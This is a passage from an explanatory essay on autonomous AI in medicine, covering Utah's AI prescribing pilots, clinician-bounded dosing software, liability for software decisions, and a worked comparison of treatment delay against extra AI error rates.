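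Utah has since expanded to four pilots, according to Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026). In one, the system may issue first prescriptions for acne, but doctors must review every case (WBAP, *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*, 2026). According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the system in a pilot with the company Legion must hand over to a clinician if it detects signs such as suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy.

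Some approved devices already adjust treatment within limits set by a clinician. Innolitics describes UpDoc, FDA-cleared software that gives insulin instructions to people with diabetes. The clinician chooses the type of insulin, the maximum dose, the glucose target and the rules for changing the dose, and the software calculates the dose. A hospital could use the same design for the woman. Her doctor would write the plan tonight, including the readings at which the system should order a test or call the team.

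### Who is liable when a system acts

A doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it, but when software issues one, it isn't clear that the software's maker takes on the same responsibility. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says the courts have not settled this, mostly because few such cases have reached them. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

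Utah's agreement leaves injured patients free to sue. It also protects the doctor whose name appears on a renewal from professional discipline if she had no other role in it and no contact with the patient. That is fair to the doctor, who made no decision, but it means no licensed person answers to the medical board for that renewal.

A patient could sue the doctor for following the system's bad advice, the hospital for choosing or maintaining the system badly, or the maker for a defect. American law protects makers from many claims under state law if the device went through the FDA's most demanding approval process, but generally not if it had the simpler clearance that most software receives. In the European Union, a new directive treats software as a product and makes its maker liable for defects without proof of negligence, for products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

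Liability can also distort decisions. If a doctor overrides a warning and the patient dies, a lawyer can use the record of the override against her, so following the system may look safer even when she thinks it is wrong. A hospital that wants honest overrides should tell its staff in writing that it will not treat a reasoned override as misconduct.

### How much to leave to a clinician

The argument for more autonomy is that patients also die while they wait for a doctor. As before, suppose each hour of delay lowers a patient's chance of survival by half a percentage point. Suppose also that a system acting alone would make 3 more wrong choices per 100 patients than a doctor, and that each wrong choice lowers that patient's chance by 10 points. Its extra errors would then lower survival by an average of 0.3 points per patient, as much as a 36-minute delay. The doctor should therefore decide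 if the wait is 11 minutes, but the system would do better if the wait is 75 minutes, the average in the earlier example of a nurse with 20 calls a shift.

Doctronic makes a similar argument about access in its proposal, noting that all but five of Utah's counties have at least some shortage of primary care doctors. It adds that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy likewise compares the AI's lack of full medical records with the information that prescribers routinely have in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). This is the right comparison because the alternative to software is often a hurried doctor or no doctor.

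Doctors' organizations reply that a routine decision is also a chance to notice new problems. In a letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argues that each refill requires a clinician to check for side effects, drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), 11 of the board's 14 members signed it. The American College of Physicians adds that a refill request may reveal a worsening illness. Both groups have a professional interest in keeping this work, but their point is sound. The drugs on Doctronic's list include blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding.

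The point applies more strongly to the woman than to a repeat prescription. A doctor who examines her may see that she is tiring before any measurement shows it, and can ask whether she would accept a ventilator. Nobody has measured how many more wrong placements a system would make without that information, so the estimate of 3 in 100 above could be far too low.

Delay is a good reason to let the system call for help without permission, but only a weak reason to let it decide where a patient is treated. The hospital should also use the system only if it keeps the number of staff on duty fixed. Otherwise, managers could rely on the software to cut staff, and the longer waits that followed would seem to justify giving the system even more authority.
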